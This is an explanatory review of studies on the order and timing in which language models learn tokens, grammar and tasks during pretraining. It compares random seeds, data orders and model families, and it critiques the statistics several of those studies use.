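The average loss falls smoothly, but the loss on a single token often doesn't. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked individual tokens while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. For many of them, the loss stayed high for a while, dropped within a fairly short period and then levelled off. They described each curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

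loss(t) ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here λ is the sharpness of the drop, and τ is its midpoint, called the learning time. Many tokens have early learning times, and progressively fewer have later ones. Because the drops happen at different times, their average is a smooth curve even when each drop is sharp.

Tokens in books, papers and general web text were learned earliest on average, followed by tokens in mathematics and then code. Rare tokens were learned later than common ones, and tokens that a model can predict only from a long context were learned later than those that need just a few words. These patterns fit the move from common words to longer phrases, but the averages don't show whether another run would learn the same tokens at the same times.

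Wang and colleagues compared three runs with different seeds and found that the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time and in about the same way. However, they show only representative examples and give no overall measure of agreement, so we can't tell how typical these tokens are. The correlation of 0.84 from Chang and colleagues is better evidence, although their model was less than a tenth the size of Wang's.

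Chang and colleagues also saw the surprisal of some tokens drop suddenly at about the same step across runs. Each run got its documents in a different order, and the mix of text was the same throughout training, so no particular document can be the cause. They argue that the model must have reached a state that made the token learnable, probably because it had learned something else first. That would help explain why the order repeats. But the drops don't show what the earlier skill was, or whether the model needed a specific skill rather than just more training.

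Wang and colleagues did calculate an overall correlation in a simpler setting, where models learned modular arithmetic instead of language. They trained two small models on expressions of ten different lengths, one with equal numbers of each length and the other with mostly short ones. For each test expression, they counted how many others the model had learned before it. These counts correlated at 0.87 between the two models. Because the counts are ranks, this equals Spearman's rho.

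Part of this agreement arises because the expressions vary widely in difficulty, and both models learned short ones before long ones. The comparison also leaves out about 4,000 of the 10,000 test expressions, because at least one model did not learn them within the measured period. Agreement was looser for expressions learned late, and the researchers call the order "globally stable but locally variable". The looser agreement on late expressions is discouraging for anyone who wants early warning of a dangerous capability, because such capabilities will probably be among the last that a model learns.

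### Grammar tests

A model can predict a token without having learned a skill. It might predict "are" after "the dogs" because it has seen that phrase thousands of times, or because it has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs. Research on grammar tried to detect the second kind of learning, and began earlier than most of the work on tokens.

Choshen and colleagues took their 67 grammar tests, each with 1,000 sentence pairs, from BLiMP. In each pair, one sentence is correct and the other contains a single error. For example, "Galileo had talked to Bell" is correct and "This car had talked to Bell" is not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A model's performance vector is the list of its 67 accuracies at one checkpoint, and the correlations below are Pearson correlations between these vectors.

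Test results from four copies of a tiny GPT-2 with different seeds were uncorrelated before training. The correlation was very high by step 10,000 and stayed high from then on. Perplexity was still 10.9 at step 10,000, compared with 6.7 at step 70,000, so largely the same tests were easy for each copy while the models still had a lot of language left to learn.

At equal perplexity, the correlation between the tiny model and a larger GPT-2 was above 0.9. The two sizes also tended to get the same sentence pairs right, with an agreement on individual pairs of 0.83, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A later study made a similar comparison with the OPT models, which cover a much wider range of sizes.

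The training text mattered more than the seed, and it seems to matter most early in training. When the tiny model learned from film subtitles, news or web pages instead of Wikipedia and books, its performance vector was less like the original, but the difference shrank as training went on.

Choshen and colleagues then made a stronger claim, that learning is approximately one-dimensional, meaning that a model's average score is enough to predict which grammar tests it passes. To check this, they compared each of several checkpoints of the larger model with the tiny model's whole training run. The correlation was highest where the two models had about the same average accuracy, and it fell on either side of that point. This result was not guaranteed, because two models with an average of 65% could easily have been good at different things.

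The claim is weaker for models that differ more. The tiny GPT-2 had correlations of only 0.6 to 0.8 with finished models trained by other groups. It was more like an LSTM, an older type of network, than like the large GPT-2, even when trained on the same kind of web text as the large model. Its best average accuracy was only 67%, so if models do learn grammar along a single path, this evidence covers only the early part of it.

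### A similar score profile is not a shared order

Choshen and colleagues describe these results as a consistent order of learning, but correlated scores are only indirect evidence of order. Suppose two runs have the same scores on 65 of the tests throughout training. On the other two tests, P and Q, run 1 scores 81% and 78% at step 10,000, while run 2 scores 78% and 81%. By step 20,000, both runs score 90% on both. The correlation between the performance vectors is close to 1 at every checkpoint, but if a test counts as learned at 80%, run 1 learns P first and run 2 learns Q first.

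Tests whose scores hardly change during training can also inflate the correlation between models. Since the two sentences in a pair are almost identical, word frequency alone sometimes decides the answer. Choshen and colleagues found that a unigram model, which ignores context, scores 100% on seven of the 67 tests, 98% on another and 0% on eight more. Two models that followed word frequency on these 16 tests would both score about 100% on eight and 0% on the other eight. Even if their scores on the remaining 51 tests were unrelated and fell anywhere between 50% and 90%, the expected correlation across all 67 would be about 0.87.

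The tiny GPT-2 only partly matched the unigram model early in training. From the outset, it did well on six of the eight tests that the unigram model got right, but also on four of the eight where the unigram model scored 0%. On three others of those eight, GPT-2 also started at 0% and then improved. Its correlation with the unigram model was strong at first but dropped quickly. It then resembled the bigram model more than any other n-gram model, until that similarity declined too. Grammar scores therefore go through some of the same stages as token predictions.

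Early in training, the tiny GPT-2 was even closer to two models that ignore word order than to the n-gram models, which use it. One of the two averaged over all the preceding words and the other over only the last five. Later, the n-gram models matched it better. This suggests that the language models first learn which words tend to occur together and only later how to arrange them. This shift is also harder to explain by word frequency alone.

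The earlier comparison with a 5-gram model suggests the same thing. But the neural models could as easily share shortcuts as grammatical skills.

### A direct measurement of order

In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models with different seeds on a small set of Wikipedia articles. Every 100 steps, they tested each model on 96 probes, which are short tests of grammar or meaning, and they ranked the probes by when the model learned them. A model had learned a probe when it reached 90% of its own final accuracy on it. All the models ended above 50% accuracy on 64 of the probes. The average rank correlation between two seeds' learning orders was 0.743.

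A rho of 0.743 shows that the learning orders are clearly related, but far from fixed. For most data, it corresponds to a tau of about 0.55, which means that roughly 77% of probe pairs have the same order in two seeds and 23% are reversed. With 64 probes, that is about 460 reversed pairs out of 2,016. Reversals are probably most common between probes that models learn at about the same time.

The relative threshold can also inflate the correlation between runs. If a probe counts as acquired at 90% of its final accuracy, one that ends at 55% is acquired at 49.5%, which is below chance, so an untrained model may pass it immediately. If the same probes do this in every run, they come first in every ranking, even though passing them required no learning. Noise in the curves lowers the correlation, because it shuffles probes whose true order is stable.

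Evanson and colleagues also asked whether a model has to finish learning an easy skill before it starts on a harder one. They divided the 64 probes into early, middle and late groups, and 95% of the probes were already improving within the first 300 steps. The late group improved from the beginning, but more slowly. This doesn't contradict the sudden changes that Chang and colleagues saw in single tokens, because a probe averages over many sentences. But if all the probes improve at once, their order only reflects how fast they improve, so a stable order isn't evidence that one skill depends on another. Choosing a different threshold can also change the order of two probes.

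They then compared the models with children on three skills that children learn in a known order: simple sentences, questions and relative clauses. They tested the models on subject-verb agreement in each type of sentence. Forty-six of the 48 models followed the children's order, compared with about eight expected if each model had learned the skills in a random order.

The models had not learned the hardest of these skills. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", a model can get the verb right by using either the subject, "cat", or the nearest noun, "lady". In "the cats of the lady are hungry", only the subject gives the right answer. When Evanson and colleagues separated the two kinds of sentence, their models never did better than chance on the second kind for relative clauses, and barely reached chance for questions. Their overall scores were above chance because using the nearest noun works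 on the first kind. The models also favored plural verbs early in training, so for a time their accuracy depended on whether the right answer was plural.

Forty-six of the seeds agreed on the order of three test scores, and at least one of those scores came from a shortcut. A shortcut like "match the nearest noun" relies on patterns common in almost any English text, so we would expect models to learn it at similar times whatever their seed. The order would then repeat across seeds even if the models made no shared progress in grammar.

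Frequency could also explain the order of the skills that the models did learn. Simple sentences are more common and less complex than relative clauses, and Evanson and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the effects of frequency and complexity. In the token data, frequency accounted for most of the order. If it does the same for grammar, runs should agree well on the order of two skills when one is much more common in the training text, and less well when they are about equally common.

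A large GPT-2 trained on about 200 times as much text scored above 75% on the sentences where the nearest noun gives the wrong answer, so models of this type can learn the rule with enough data. In a run that long, the overall score on the relative-clause test would rise first because of the shortcut and only later because of the rule, so a researcher who looked only at that score would date the skill too early.

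## What changes when only the random seed changes?

If word frequency sets much of the order, runs that differ only in seed should develop similarly. Van der Wal and colleagues provide the best data on this, with ten complete runs at each of five model sizes. They compared the runs' benchmark answers, internal representations and weights. They did not rank skills by emergence time, so their results are very informative about shared phases and timing but only slightly informative about order.

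### Similar scores, different answers

On the four benchmarks where the models did better than guessing (ARC-Easy, SciQ, PIQA and LAMBADA), nearly all seeds of the same size had similar accuracy throughout training. Accuracy rose mostly after step 1,000. At every size except 410 million parameters, it then fell somewhat between steps 10,000 and 100,000, most in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the fall to saturation, a known problem in small models whose internal representations have too few dimensions for the output layer.

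Two runs with the same accuracy can still get different questions right. To see how often seeds gave the same answer, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On questions with four options, two models that choose each option equally often would agree 25% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.5 then means that they choose the same answer on 62.5% of the questions.

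Agreement with the original run peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Accuracy was only starting to rise at the peak, so the high agreement doesn't show that the runs had learned the same things. The researchers suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answers.

The final kappa of 0.5 is harder to interpret because it can arise in more than one way. Two runs would get exactly this value if both had learned the answers to the same half of the questions and guessed independently on the rest. They could also get it if each had learned things that the other hadn't.

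Each run's answers also kept changing during training. Agreement between a run's current and final answers was about 0.5 from step 1,000 to step 10,000, then rose until the end of training. At step 10,000, a run's answers therefore matched those from another seed about as closely as they matched its own final answers.

These results can't show when the models learned individual skills, because there were no tests between steps 3,000 and 13,000, when much of the learning takes place. The timing is slightly clearer for gender agreement, as in "Mary saw herself", which models of all sizes began to learn between steps 100 and 1,000. Around the same time, they suddenly developed a strong preference for male words.

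### Seven linguistic probes

A model may represent a grammatical distinction internally before it can use that distinction in an answer. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for this with probes, meaning simple classifiers trained on a model's internal representations (Evanson and colleagues used the word for short tests). For example, a probe might receive the representation of "dog" and have to label it a noun. The seven probes covered parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, named entities, coreference (which words refer to the same thing), word meaning, sentiment and topic. A flexible classifier can learn to match labels even to random representations, so the training penalized complicated probes.

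The probes' scores began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off, except in the smaller models. The researchers also measured how compactly each probe could encode the labels and how much it changed from one checkpoint to the next. For each seed, they correlated all three measurements between model sizes. Averaged over the seeds, the correlations were 0.99 for the scores, 0.98 for compactness and 0.94 for change between checkpoints.

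These correlations don't show that the models share a learning order. Each is calculated from two long lists, containing the values for all seven tasks at all the checkpoints. Scores on every task start low and end high, which alone makes the lists correlate strongly. For example, if scores rise from 10% to 80% about halfway through the tested checkpoints, and two models never differ by more than 3 points on any task, the correlation is above 0.99. As with the grammar scores, the order of some tasks can be reversed between models despite such a high correlation.

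Another problem is that the printed formula averages over all 25 pairings of the five sizes, including the five that pair a size with itself, where the correlation is 1 by definition. The averaging method, the Fisher transformation, turns a correlation of 1 into infinity, so the researchers must have left these pairs out or adjusted them, but they don't report which. If they capped these correlations at 0.999, for example, an average of 0.94 would mean a correlation of only about 0.84 between different sizes. If they left the pairs out, the published numbers are right.

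The change between checkpoints also followed the learning rate, which in all the runs rose until around step 2,000 and then gradually fell. A model whose weights move less per step will usually change less between checkpoints, whatever it is learning. Some of the similarity in timing across runs may therefore come from their using the same learning rate schedule.

### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases in the weights themselves. They did this with a training map, which divides a run into a sequence of states:

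1. At every checkpoint, they calculated 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and how much they vary.
2. They rescaled each statistic across the seeds of a given size, so that it had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. They fitted a hidden Markov model to the resulting sequences. This kind of model assumes that a run is always in one of a few hidden states. Each state tends to produce certain values of the statistics, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The fitting algorithm looks for the states and chances that make the observed sequences most probable.
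4. They assigned each checkpoint to its most likely state. The sequence of states is the run's training map.

They used five states, numbered 0 to 4, because five was close to the best balance of fit and simplicity at every size. In 48 of the 50 runs, the map was a straight line from the first state to the last, with no return to an earlier state. The table shows the average step at which each transition occurred and the spread across seeds, leaving out the two exceptional runs of the 410-million-parameter model.

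| Parameters | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

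The paper's results section gives earlier steps for these transitions than the table does. It puts the 0 → 1 transition near step 1,000 and the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, while the table puts 0 → 1 between steps 2,000 and 18,000 and the next two between 18,000 and 73,000. The table is probably right, because the discussion section gives later steps that mostly agree with it.

The seeds changed state at very similar times at the four smaller sizes, but not at 410 million parameters, even when the exceptional runs are excluded. If the ± values are standard deviations, at least one of the remaining eight runs must have stayed in state 0 until after step 40,000, since no transition can happen before step 0. The largest size is also the least consistent, which is a concern for applying these results to bigger models, although five sizes are too few to establish a trend.

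The states may not correspond to stages of learning, because they describe weights, which can change without the model gaining a skill. The researchers also fitted the states separately for each model size, so state 2 in one size may have little in common with state 2 in another. If the weights drift steadily in one direction, a five-state model may just divide the drift into five pieces. All the runs would then have the same straight map even if training had no distinct phases.

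### The two runs that went wrong

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. They were the only runs whose final accuracy on a benchmark was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and the only ones with loss spikes (sudden jumps in training loss). They entered state 2 too early and never reached state 3. The size and spread of the weights fell in healthy runs during the transition to state 3, but in these two runs the spread of the singular values, which describe how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions, grew and then collapsed. Both runs fell back to an earlier state, and their accuracy dropped sharply.

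Ten runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. Two failed, so the true rate at this size could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. None of the 40 runs at smaller sizes failed this way.

A run can also pass its tests at the normal times and then collapse. Its acquisition order still counts as normal because the first-checkpoint rule ignores later declines.

The maps of the two outliers looked abnormal long before their benchmark scores fell, which suggests that a developer could spot a bad run early. Van der Wal and colleagues tested this by predicting each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. Counts from complete runs explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy at 410 million parameters, but predictions from partial runs were unreliable until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, which is 84% of the way through training.

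Even the 99% is less impressive than it looks, because it seems to come mostly from one very bad run. The paper's table of regression results lists one value per run, and the values sum to zero, so they seem to be predicted scores in standard deviations. If so, seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of the variation. Its value is −2.80, compared with −0.57 for seed 3 and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight runs. A regression on four independent counts in ten runs would also explain about 44% of the variance by chance. At the smaller sizes, where no run failed, the counts explained between 3% and 75% of the variance, and the researchers don't consider those maps predictive.

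### Runs grow apart and then closer together

Benchmark answers are a coarse way to compare runs, because a model can change its probabilities a good deal without changing its answer. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each size. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If two runs give token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), it is

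KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s))

summed over all tokens. It is zero if the runs make the same prediction and grows as they differ. Averaged over 4,662 positions in the test text, it went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, all the models gave every token about the same probability, so the runs were fairly similar.
- From step 16 to step 256, the runs became much more alike as they learned how common each word is.
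- From step 256 to step 2,000, they quickly grew apart as they began to use context.
- After step 2,000, they slowly became more alike again, faster in the larger models.

The smallest models' predictions differed about as much at the end of training as at the start, when none of the models had learned anything. Yet every model's loss fell throughout training, so during the third phase the runs all got better at predicting text while their predictions became less alike.

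Chang and colleagues saw only a small dip in agreement at this stage, but they measured a correlation, which can miss large differences. If two runs rank all tokens the same way but one is much more confident, their surprisals can correlate almost perfectly while their probabilities are far apart.

The divergence between runs from step 256 to step 2,000 is the best evidence here that the seed affects what a model learns first. Models can start using context in many ways, and different seeds seem to lead to different ones. Predictions for rare tokens diverged most and were less alike across seeds at the end of training than at the start. Predictions for nouns, verbs and adjectives also diverged more than those for words like "the" and "of". Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern on the BLiMP grammar pairs. However, two runs could assign different probabilities to individual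 words and still learn the same skills in the same order.

Predictions agreed more across seeds in larger models, although the 410-million-parameter runs had the least consistent training maps. Both findings can be right, because very different weights can produce the same predictions. The five seeds in this comparison also included seed 3, the milder of the two outliers, but not seed 4.

### Same timing, different place

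Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tracked how well models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They tested all 154 checkpoints from each of nine training runs of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. At each checkpoint, they measured how differently the model represented the word in two sentences and compared this with people's judgments of how related the two meanings were.

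All nine seeds acquired the skill at about the same time, with performance changing sharply at similar checkpoints. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it uses. In every seed, the head that attended most to the clue word ("marinated") changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but that head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

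This is good evidence that one skill emerges at about the same time across seeds, although some other abilities emerge at widely scattered times in the same Pythia seeds. A 14-million-parameter model also barely has this skill. By the end of training, the original run explained only 15% of the variance in people's judgments, compared with 60% for the best Pythia model. The learning rate peaks between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every run, so the schedule may have helped to line up the changes.

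Rivière and Trott say the nine runs were trained on the same batches in the same order. But van der Wal and colleagues say the seeds also changed the batches, so the position of the head could depend on the data as well as the initial weights.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement across four seeds of a tiny 3-million-parameter model. They estimated how each attention head affects the prediction of each token, then drew a map that places tokens with similar patterns close together. The maps developed very similarly across seeds, and the boundaries between stages shifted only slightly, although the study gives no figures for this.

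The clearest difference was in how the models formed what the researchers call the "spacing fin", a group of spaces and line breaks that sticks out of the map. All four models ended up with one. In seeds 1 and 2, some of these tokens split off from the main body of the map during training, but in seeds 3 and 4 they didn't. The researchers don't know why, and comparing only the finished models would not have revealed the difference.

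### How much does the order of the data matter?

A random reshuffle leaves the mix of text nearly constant throughout training. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested a much larger change in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, training Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens in random order and in three sorted orders. They sorted the text by the age at which people typically learn its words, by word frequency, and by the variety of its verbs. They trained models of up to 410 million parameters in all four orders, and a 1-billion-parameter model in only the random and verb-variety orders.

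They then fitted one hidden Markov model to the 14-million-parameter runs from all four orders, so that a state meant the same thing in each. The runs went through the same states in the same sequence but spent different amounts of time in them. Sorting by frequency lengthened one phase, and the other two sorted orders lengthened a later one. If sorting the data doesn't rearrange the phases, an ordinary reshuffle probably won't either. But the result comes from the smallest model, and the states may again be arbitrary divisions of a gradual change.

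Individual skills were less stable than the phases. Sorting the training data by verb variety raised final accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 points on average across models of up to 410 million parameters, but it didn't help at 410 million. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases like "at least three" by about 14 points. A drop that large can keep a skill below a fixed accuracy threshold and so put it last in the acquisition order, even though the phases look unchanged.

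Elgaar and Amiri can't say whether the difficulty of the text caused these effects, because sorting also changed the subject matter over time. Sorting by frequency, for example, put much of the computer code near the beginning and much of the general web text near the end.

### Separating the initial weights from the data order

Most of these comparisons change the initial weights and the data order together. The PolyPythias release includes six extra runs of a 160-million-parameter model to separate the two effects, three that change only the data order and three that change only the initial weights. The PolyPythias paper doesn't analyze these runs.

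Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) did use them in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, which estimates how far each piece of training text moved a model toward its final weights. Literature had more influence early in training, and science and technology had more later. This shift appeared in nearly all of the 18 runs, though seed 3 of the 410-million-parameter model was again an exception. The data order seemed to affect the results somewhat more than the initial weights did.

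However, the weights-only runs may not actually differ in their initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that these runs share both their initial weights and their data order with the original Pythia model. If so, they would look very similar to one another, and the initial weights would seem less important than they are.

Tang and colleagues used two other models that share a data order but have different initial weights. They studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's preference, such as a favorite animal, from number sequences the teacher wrote. They counted how often a student favored the animal more than every control model did. This happened in 47% of training attempts when teacher and student shared only their initial weights, in 16% when they shared only their data order, and in 19% when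 they shared neither. The initial weights apparently leave a trace that survives 300 billion tokens of training. That trace helps transmit preferences, but it may not affect when skills emerge.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained models with three data orders and five sets of initial weights. Data order and initial weights had about equal effects on how the models behaved on unfamiliar kinds of examples, but neither affected accuracy on test examples similar to the training data.

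A seed's effect may depend on the particular combination of initial weights and data order, in which case it makes little sense to ask which of the two matters more. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took the initial weights and data orders of ten seeds and trained all ninety new combinations in full. A seed's original score on a later fine-tuning test was almost uncorrelated with how its weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how its data order did with other weights (0.02). Each combination had only one run, though, so some of this could be noise from other sources.

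If emergence times also depend on the combination of initial weights and data order, a study that changes only one of them can be misleading. Ten models with different initial weights might all learn two skills in the same order on one shuffle of the data, but in different orders on another.

### Repeated runs of larger models

Most seed experiments on models above 410 million parameters report scores rather than the order in which skills are learned. The largest is still by Madaan and colleagues, who trained ten 7-billion-parameter models using the Llama 2 design. The 21 checkpoints from each run could be used to roughly measure that order, but the published averages over checkpoints can't show whether any two skills changed places between runs. All ten runs also used the same data order, so they can't show the effect of changing it.

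In other experiments, the amount of variation depended heavily on the test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds, changing the initial weights and data order together. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, while the BLiMP grammar score varied by 1.6 points. The paper tested whether a short first stage of training on artificial data improves the model. The estimated effect on grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9 depending on the seed, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit. The much larger swings in *Physics of Language Models* came from eight seeds, with 100 billion training tokens each.

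Stable averages across seeds are weak evidence that two particular skills are learned in the same order. If the skills swap places, one arrives later and the other earlier, and these changes can cancel out in an average over many tasks.

Ai2's *DataDecide* (2025) may be the best place to look for such swaps. It varied the training data, model size, initial weights and data order, and released all its models and test results. It includes models with 1 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the largest PolyPythias model. If the repeated runs have enough intermediate checkpoints, researchers could rank skills by when they emerge in each run and count how often two skills swap places.

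## Do different model families learn tasks in the same order?

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether models from different developers learn skills in the same order. They tested ten models: three sizes of OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), OLMo 3 7B, Amber, Crystal and four sizes of Pythia (410 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion).

The test is based on the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, models learn skills as if they were following a planned curriculum, even though their training documents mostly arrive in shuffled order. The hypothesis has three parts: composite tasks emerge after the simple tasks they combine, different models learn the tasks in much the same order, and a model's internal representations reflect that order.

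### From copying to multistep problems

Models that have only been pretrained don't reliably follow instructions, so for many of the tasks the researchers put a few solved examples in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. Across the ten models, the tasks emerged in roughly five stages.

| Stage | Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| 1 | Simple reference | "Alice told Bob that she would be late." Who is "she"? | Alice |
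| 2 | Capital letters | b | B |
| 3 | "-ing" forms | run | running |
| 3 | Plurals | child | children |
| 4 | Translation | hello | bonjour |
| 5 | Translation, then capitals | hello | BONJOUR |
| 5 | Three-step arithmetic | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |

The tasks in the first stage need only the text in the prompt. To capitalize letters, a model must learn 26 pairings, while to translate it must learn a separate fact for every word, and many words are rare. The last stage is a long tail of harder tasks and composite tasks. Liu and colleagues identified the stages by looking at a chart of emergence times, so the boundaries are approximate.

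### How closely the orders match

With an absolute threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between the orders in which two models learn the tasks averages 0.81 across the 45 pairs of models. It ranges from 0.64, for Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 13B, to 0.93, for any two of OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 7B. Without ties, two models with a correlation of 0.81 would typically learn about 19% of task pairs in opposite orders, compared with about 27% at a correlation of 0.64.

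The average correlation of 0.81 doesn't by itself show whether models agree on the order of tasks of similar difficulty. If two models agreed only on whether each task belongs in the first, middle or last third of the list, their expected correlation would already be 0.89. Noise in the emergence times lowers the observed correlation, so the true agreement is probably better than 0.81.

The correlations Liu and colleagues published for each pair also show how much the model family matters. The averages below count OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 as separate families, as the researchers do.

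| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10 | 0.82 |
| Different families | 35 | 0.81 |
| Pythia models only | 6 | 0.82 |
| OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B, Amber and Crystal | 6 | 0.89 |

Two models from the same family agree hardly more on learning order than two from different families. The Pythia models don't agree visibly more, even though they were all trained on the same data in the same order. Size and overall ability seem to matter more than family. OLMo 2 1B has a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B, which a different developer trained on a different dataset, but only 0.72 with OLMo 2 13B. The four models with about 7 billion parameters agree well, although they come from three families and two organizations.

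Some of this may come from ties in last place, since two models of similar ability probably fail many of the same tasks.

The comparison also lacks a seed baseline, because each model is a single run. Crystal and OLMo 2 7B correlate at 0.92, but nobody knows whether two seeds of OLMo 2 7B would agree any better. Evanson and colleagues found agreement of 0.743 between seeds, but they used much smaller models, other tests and a relative threshold, so the two figures don't show that families agree better than seeds do.

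### What different data did to Amber and Crystal

Amber and Crystal come closest to a pair that differs mainly in training data, with text and code scheduled differently. The orders in which they learn tasks correlate at 0.87, somewhat above the average for all pairs. Crystal's order correlates slightly more strongly with those of OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, at 0.92 each.

So a large change in the data mix left most of the order in place, at least for these tasks. But none of the 91 tasks requires writing code, and the two schedules differ most in their use of code. A programming task could well have moved a long way in the order. The study also covers at most the first trillion tokens, and Crystal trained on general text for about a third of those, so many of the easier tasks may have emerged before its training turned to code.

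Amber and Crystal also differ in architecture, which could have raised or lowered the correlation. Elgaar and Amiri changed only the order of the text, and some skills still ended up with quite different scores.

### A relative threshold weakens the agreement

Liu and colleagues also recalculated the correlations under four other rules for when a task has emerged, using nine of the ten models and leaving out Pythia 2.8B.

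| Rule for emergence | Pairs | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accuracy (main analysis) | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 50% accuracy | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Changing the absolute threshold makes little difference. The main analysis averages 0.82 on the same 36 pairs, so requiring three passes in a row lowers the agreement by only about 0.03. A relative threshold lowers it by about 0.3. The lowest value, 0.08 for Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B, is statistically indistinguishable from no relationship.

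The rows are not strictly comparable, because the set of tasks seems to have changed. The main text describes 91 tasks, 53 of them simple, but the paper's lists contain only 86, of which 48 are simple and 38 are composite. In the recalculations, each pair of models shares between 93 and 107 tasks. These mismatches are too small to explain a drop of 0.3, but they make the exact averages less certain.

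Liu and colleagues attribute this to weak models passing a relative threshold without being able to do the task. They argue that a model reaches an absolute threshold when its method for the task starts to work, perhaps because the parts of the network that the method needs have formed. On this view, tasks become possible for different models in the same order.

The correlations for individual pairs of models can test this. If weak models cause the problem, agreement should fall most in pairs of one weak and one strong model, and only a little in pairs of strong models.

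| Pair | 50% accuracy | 50% of own best score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 13B | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

The mismatched pairs lose the most, as the explanation predicts. But pairs of strong models also lose more than 0.2, so weak models can't fully explain the loss.

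Run length isn't enough to explain the pattern either. Pythia models stop at 300 billion tokens, and a model that trains longer can reach a higher best score, which changes the thresholds set relative to that score. But the researchers followed Amber for a trillion tokens, like the OLMo models, and its order still resembled those of the Pythia models (0.70 to 0.76) more than those of the OLMo models (0.28 to 0.59).

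Part of the researchers' explanation is also wrong as stated. They write that a stronger model might never meet a relative threshold that a weaker one meets early, but every model reaches half of its own best score by the time it achieves that best score.

Noise is a likely second cause. If a model never gets more than two of 20 questions right, half of its best score is one right answer, so its emergence time on that task is the first checkpoint with a lucky guess. If it never gets any right, the rule counts the task as learned at the very first checkpoint, because zero is at least half of zero, unless the researchers made an exception. An absolute threshold ranks both tasks last, which agrees with the ranking for any other model that failed them. Switching to relative thresholds therefore replaces these matching ranks with emergence times that mean very little.

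Liu and colleagues state that their absolute thresholds are above chance for all tasks. This is true of the 80% threshold but not the 50% one. Some of the logic tasks have 12 true-or-false questions, and a model that guesses has a 61% chance of getting at least half of them right. Every model could reach 50% on these tasks almost immediately, so the average of 0.86 is probably a little too high.

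The absolute threshold is better for measuring when a model can do a task, and with it the agreement between models' learning orders is substantial. But it reflects both how well a model eventually does on a task and when in training it makes most of its progress. The relative threshold removes much of the effect of final performance, and the agreement is then much lower. Models seem to be more similar in which tasks are hard for them than in when they improve on each task.

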